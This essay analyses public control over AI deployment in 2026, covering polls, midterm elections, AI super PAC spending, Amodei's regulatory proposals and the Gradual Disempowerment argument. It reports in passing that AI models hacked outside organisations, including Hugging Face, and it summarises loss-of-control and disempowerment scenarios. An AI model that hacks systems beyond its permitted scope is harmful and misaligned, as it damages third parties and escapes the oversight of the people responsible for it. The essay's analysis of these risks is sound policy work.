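The public's control over AI depends on whether voters and their representatives can know how organisations are deploying it, make decisions about its deployment, enforce those decisions and reverse them. Passing more laws doesn't necessarily increase that control. The gap between research and policy affects some of these four abilities more than others.

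### Know, decide, enforce, reverse

The gap badly weakens the public's ability to know how AI is used. California's experts recommended incident reporting so that officials would hear about accidents, but legislators defined incidents so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report its models' hack of Hugging Face. In New York, nobody knows how many employers use software to reject applicants. This lack of knowledge also weakens the other three abilities, because voters can't object to systems they don't know about.

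The gap's effect on public decision-making is less clear. The gap weakens it when officials fail to act, but not necessarily when they reject a proposal. A governor who reads the experts' advice and vetoes a bill has made a decision. But House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026 without any reaching the floor, and meanwhile companies kept releasing models largely on their own terms.

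An unenforced rule is part of the gap, and it can also mislead people. Someone who hears that New York City requires bias audits may assume the city has dealt with the problem. Newsom feared that SB 1047 would create the same false sense of security.

Reversing an AI deployment is harder than reversing a policy, which governments can often do quickly. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office. Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check because its caseworkers were still doing the job by hand. If the city had dismissed them and relied on the software for five years, it would have had to hire and train new staff while applicants waited. Collingridge warned about this kind of dependence, which grows while AI spreads without rules. Some deployments are permanent, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a developer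 publishes them.

### The argument that the gap erodes democracy

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Governments serve ordinary people partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI does most of this work, a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what wage earners think, much as the rulers of some oil-rich states depend little on taxpayers.

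Each step in handing work to AI can look sensible. A company that automates can undercut one that doesn't, and a ministry that relies on AI advice works faster. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on politics and win rules that let them automate further. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could happen without any single transformative advance, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe in which humans permanently lose influence over their future.

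On this view, effective laws are one of the few ways people can keep their influence once institutions no longer need their labour. Every year without such laws leaves more decisions to companies and makes those decisions harder to take back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the more sudden danger that a fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse.

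The early steps of the argument fit the cases better than the later ones. Britain can test frontier models only if their developers agree, and for a few weeks the American government was also an obstacle. The EU's code would have done little if no large developer had signed it. But none of the governments in these cases has stopped needing its citizens' work or taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments may still be able to interrupt that progress, or at least stop particular deployments, as Amsterdam's alderman did, so the argument is stronger as a warning than as a forecast.

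### The argument that the gap is democracy at work

AI governance researchers are unelected, but their recommendations contain judgements about which harms matter and how much safety is worth. Voters choose politicians to weigh such things against jobs, energy prices and national defence. If every expert recommendation became law, the gap between research and policy would disappear, but voting would lose much of its purpose.

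Rules that experts write can also be outside voters' control. Thirteen expert chairs drafted the EU's code for AI models, and no parliament voted on it. Amsterdam's officials followed researchers' advice for years before telling the elected council about the pilot. In both places, the gap between research and practice was small, but voters had little say.

Amodei wants faster action, but he sees reasons for governments to move slowly. He concedes that they have "grave powers" and that it is usually best if they don't use them hastily. He also accepts a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He thinks a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks, which is close to a defence of Newsom's veto.

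This argument covers only some of the gap. A refusal is democratic if an identifiable official made it, gave reasons in public and can lose office over it. Newsom's veto and Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order both meet that standard. The EU's decision to drop discrimination from the mandatory list of risks does not, because unelected chairs made it after companies had sent confidential papers to governments. Inaction is even harder to defend this way, because voters can't easily tell whom to blame for a bill that never came to a vote.

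### The argument that speed is the real threat

Amodei compares the pace of Congress to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than four years later.

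As a hypothetical example, suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of these tasks doubles every six months. Over a three-year legislative process it doubles six times, so the finished law applies to systems that can complete 64-hour tasks. If the length doubles every three months instead, it doubles twelve times and reaches 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. To keep it to 64 hours, legislators would have to finish in half the time, or 18 months.

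If this is right, the other fixes won't be enough, because even if officials understood the research perfectly and ignored every lobbyist, they would still pass laws too late.

Slow lawmaking explains little of the gap so far, since Taiwan's legislature acted within months when it wanted to. But it could become the main obstacle if AI keeps accelerating, and it is harder to solve. A government can act faster if it gives officials standing powers to use without a new vote, but those powers are also easier to abuse. Amodei proposes letting the government block a model's release, but only over four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protections against political favouritism. Even with those limits, voters would have to trust whoever held the power. The alternative is to slow down the technology,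 which a large majority of Americans say they want.

### What people tell pollsters

Comparing policy with public opinion partly tests these arguments. Policy should roughly follow what voters want if officials reject researchers' advice on voters' behalf, but it could stay far from public opinion for years if companies make the real decisions.

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026.

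| Poll | Date | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| Economist/YouGov | October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News | January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
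| CBS News/YouGov | September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

The wording probably explains much of the 22-point spread. Quinnipiac's question tied the slowdown to checking safety, a condition few people would oppose, while CBS News attached no condition. Fox News polled in January, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before AI models hacked outside organisations, so the worry is not just a reaction to this year's incidents.

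Federal policy has not followed these views. In September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought his administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Europe shows signs of a similar split. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reports from a survey in six countries that citizens do not favour deregulation or unchecked innovation in AI. It also finds that the European Commission's AI plan of that year mentions innovation 62 times in 25 pages and citizens six times. A year later, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. They tightened other rules in the same law,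 so this was not simply deregulation, but the delay went against the general direction of opinion in the survey.

### Why a majority is not a mandate

A majority can think AI is moving too fast without a majority supporting any particular law. Suppose that 64 of 100 voters hold this view. Of these, 26 want the government to license new models, 22 want to ban new data centres and 16 want companies to pay more for the harm they cause. The other 74 voters could defeat even the most popular proposal, licensing. In reality many people would accept their second choice, and legislatures exist to find such compromises.

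Pollsters also seldom ask what people would give up. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, and roughly half said it about promoting innovation. A legislator may have to choose among these goals, even though someone can sincerely value all three.

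People may also change their minds once they discuss a proposal, as many in Taiwan's citizens' assembly did about making platforms disclose their algorithms.

Voters who want stricter rules may not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI, but Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in the same month.

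The polls undermine one defence of inaction, that voters don't care about the risks or prefer faster AI development. An official may be right to reject a slowdown that most people want, but should tell them why. Trump's reason is competition with China, which slightly less than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll considered highly important.

### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won back Congress in the November midterms. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses exit polls to report that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed local data centres and still voted for their party.

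Calling the result a vote for AI regulation would therefore be a stretch. In a separate analysis of the exit polls, CBS News (2026) reports that economic issues hurt the Republicans. In Ohio, opponents of a local data centre favoured the Democrat Sherrod Brown, but so did people who rated the economy badly, according to election-night figures from CBS News (2026). Many voters will have belonged to both groups, so those figures cannot show which issue decided their vote.

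The results of ballot measures were much clearer. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41. Data centres suit local votes because they have an address, use land and power that the neighbours care about, and often need permission. None of this applies to the release of a new model, and these voters had no comparable vote on what companies train in the data centres.

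### Money from AI companies

AI interests spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle to influence who would write the rules, according to Stan. The money came from two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. The other, Public First, favours stricter safety rules, and its main backers include Anthropic.

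The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation. Bores later said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

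In November, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest sum in a competitive race. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", also lost. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

That may be too modest, because winning seats is only one purpose of such spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage from legislators' fear of them, and the same may be true of AI. A member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores might avoid sponsoring an AI bill, and no election result would show it. In the general election, Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats, where money can earn a future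 legislator's goodwill without affecting the outcome.

The results suggest that AI companies can't win elections just by spending money. But even the campaign for stricter regulation relied heavily on an AI company's money, so the industry helps set the terms on both sides of the debate that voters hear.

### Who sets the pace now

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On a Saturday in September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Trump refused to slow down, and no federal law has imposed a limit, so the decision stayed with the companies.

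On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His reasons, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

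A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also roughly what most Americans say they want. But no voter or official could have demanded the delay, and none can extend it. Anthropic set the standard, decides when it has met that standard, and can change its mind.

Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. It would also set a "speed limit" by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to build better ones, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted for itself. He considers a complete halt "infeasible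 and undesirable".

Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's call for regulation, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits that week (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In September, Sacks had argued that product liability, rather than official approval, should discipline AI companies, and that companies could slow down on their own (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

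Sacks is right that companies don't need a law to slow down, as Anthropic's delay shows. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good reason for a rule that binds everyone.

The charge of regulatory capture should be taken seriously. Anthropic already does some of what the law would require, so the new costs would fall more heavily on its competitors. In October it also circulated a bill that Hashim considered much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But Amodei's plan includes two provisions that a company seeking only protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for. The plan would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and it would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both provisions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

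Carpenter and Moss's test cannot settle the matter yet, because it depends on how policy has shifted and Congress hasn't passed anything. Amodei's motives will matter less than details such as who accredits the auditors and how large a company must be before the rules apply. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, sensibly argues that Trump is wrong to oppose regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

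### Does the power to contest matter more than consultation?

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that people need ways to challenge decisions about AI as well as chances to give their views beforehand. Their argument is aimed mainly at AI companies that consult the public, though much of it applies to governments.

Nobody can say once and for all what the public interest requires. A poll measures the majority's preference, but the majority may not notice a threat that mainly affects a minority. A citizens' assembly can examine an issue in more depth, but the organiser chooses the participants and the questions, and decides which recommendations are feasible. People who weren't included, or whose concerns weren't on the agenda, therefore need another way to challenge decisions. The possibility of a challenge also gives those in power a reason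 to keep listening after the consultation ends.

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for contestation. People must be able to organise, since a lone complainant rarely has the time or expertise to take on a company. Power must be divided, so that whoever made a decision is not the only judge of it. And critics need information from sources that the decision-maker doesn't control. They see contestation as an addition to consultation, not a replacement for it.

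The cases mostly support these conditions. Consultation rarely exposed failures once a rule or system was in use, but outsiders with access to records exposed them in New York and Amsterdam. The ballot measures on data centres met at least two of the conditions, because residents could organise and their vote took the decision away from the developer. These measures had far more effect than opinion polls about the pace of AI, although the polls also showed large majorities.

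Exposing a failure does not always lead to its correction, as the State Comptroller found in New York. Amsterdam's Participation Council was organised and well informed, yet the project continued until an alderman stopped it. A formal right to challenge a decision can also be of little use. Parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could go to court, but for years the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh rules the government used to reclaim their benefits.

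Companies can also contest decisions, and they are usually better at it because they have lawyers, trade associations and super PACs. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. More rights to challenge rules could therefore help companies more than the public, unless somebody funds the public's challenges. Cohen and Suzor recognise the cost of taking part and suggest that firms wanting more participation will probably have to fund it. But a campaign group that depends on a company's money may hesitate to attack that company.

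Liability, Sacks's preferred remedy, lets people contest AI deployment, because an injured person can sue without persuading a legislator. It suits harms with an obvious victim, such as the hack of Hugging Face. It works less well when victims don't know they have been harmed, and it comes too late for harms that money can't repair.

Taiwan is a partial exception to the argument. Its government consulted citizens and quickly passed a law, and fraudulent advertisements fell sharply, though the law gave the public no role in correcting the rules. A government can evidently make a good first decision without facing much challenge. The lack of a public role will matter more if fraudsters adapt and the ministry is slow to notice.

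### Signs that control is being kept or lost

The number of AI laws or consultations is a poor measure of democratic control. New York has a law that few employers visibly follow, and Washington has consulted hundreds of experts without passing a general AI law. Some better signs of democratic control should appear over the next two years.

| Ability | Sign that the public is keeping control | Sign that it is losing control |
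|---|---|---|
| Know | Officials learn of a serious accident from a report that the law requires | They learn of it from the press, or because the company chose to tell them |
| Decide | Congress holds a recorded vote on a frontier AI bill, even if the bill fails | Bills keep expiring without a vote while companies set the pace |
| Enforce | The EU's AI Office closes a case with a published decision; New York inspects employers that have published no audit | Investigations lapse, and agencies check only those who already comply |
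| Reverse | Legislators fix a definition that failed; agencies keep staff who can do the work without AI | An agency keeps a faulty system because it can no longer manage without it |

California is due to publish its first summary of incident reports in January 2027. If it contains little that journalists hadn't already reported, the law is not yet serving its main purpose. Any federal bill that the current Congress hasn't passed expires in early January, so sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with new leaders. A new bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A veto would at least be a decision for which voters could hold someone responsible.

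Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January. If outside evaluators can confirm publicly that the company's security and alignment have improved enough, the public will learn something about how Anthropic makes such decisions. The public will have control over them only if an official has the legal authority to make Anthropic wait longer.
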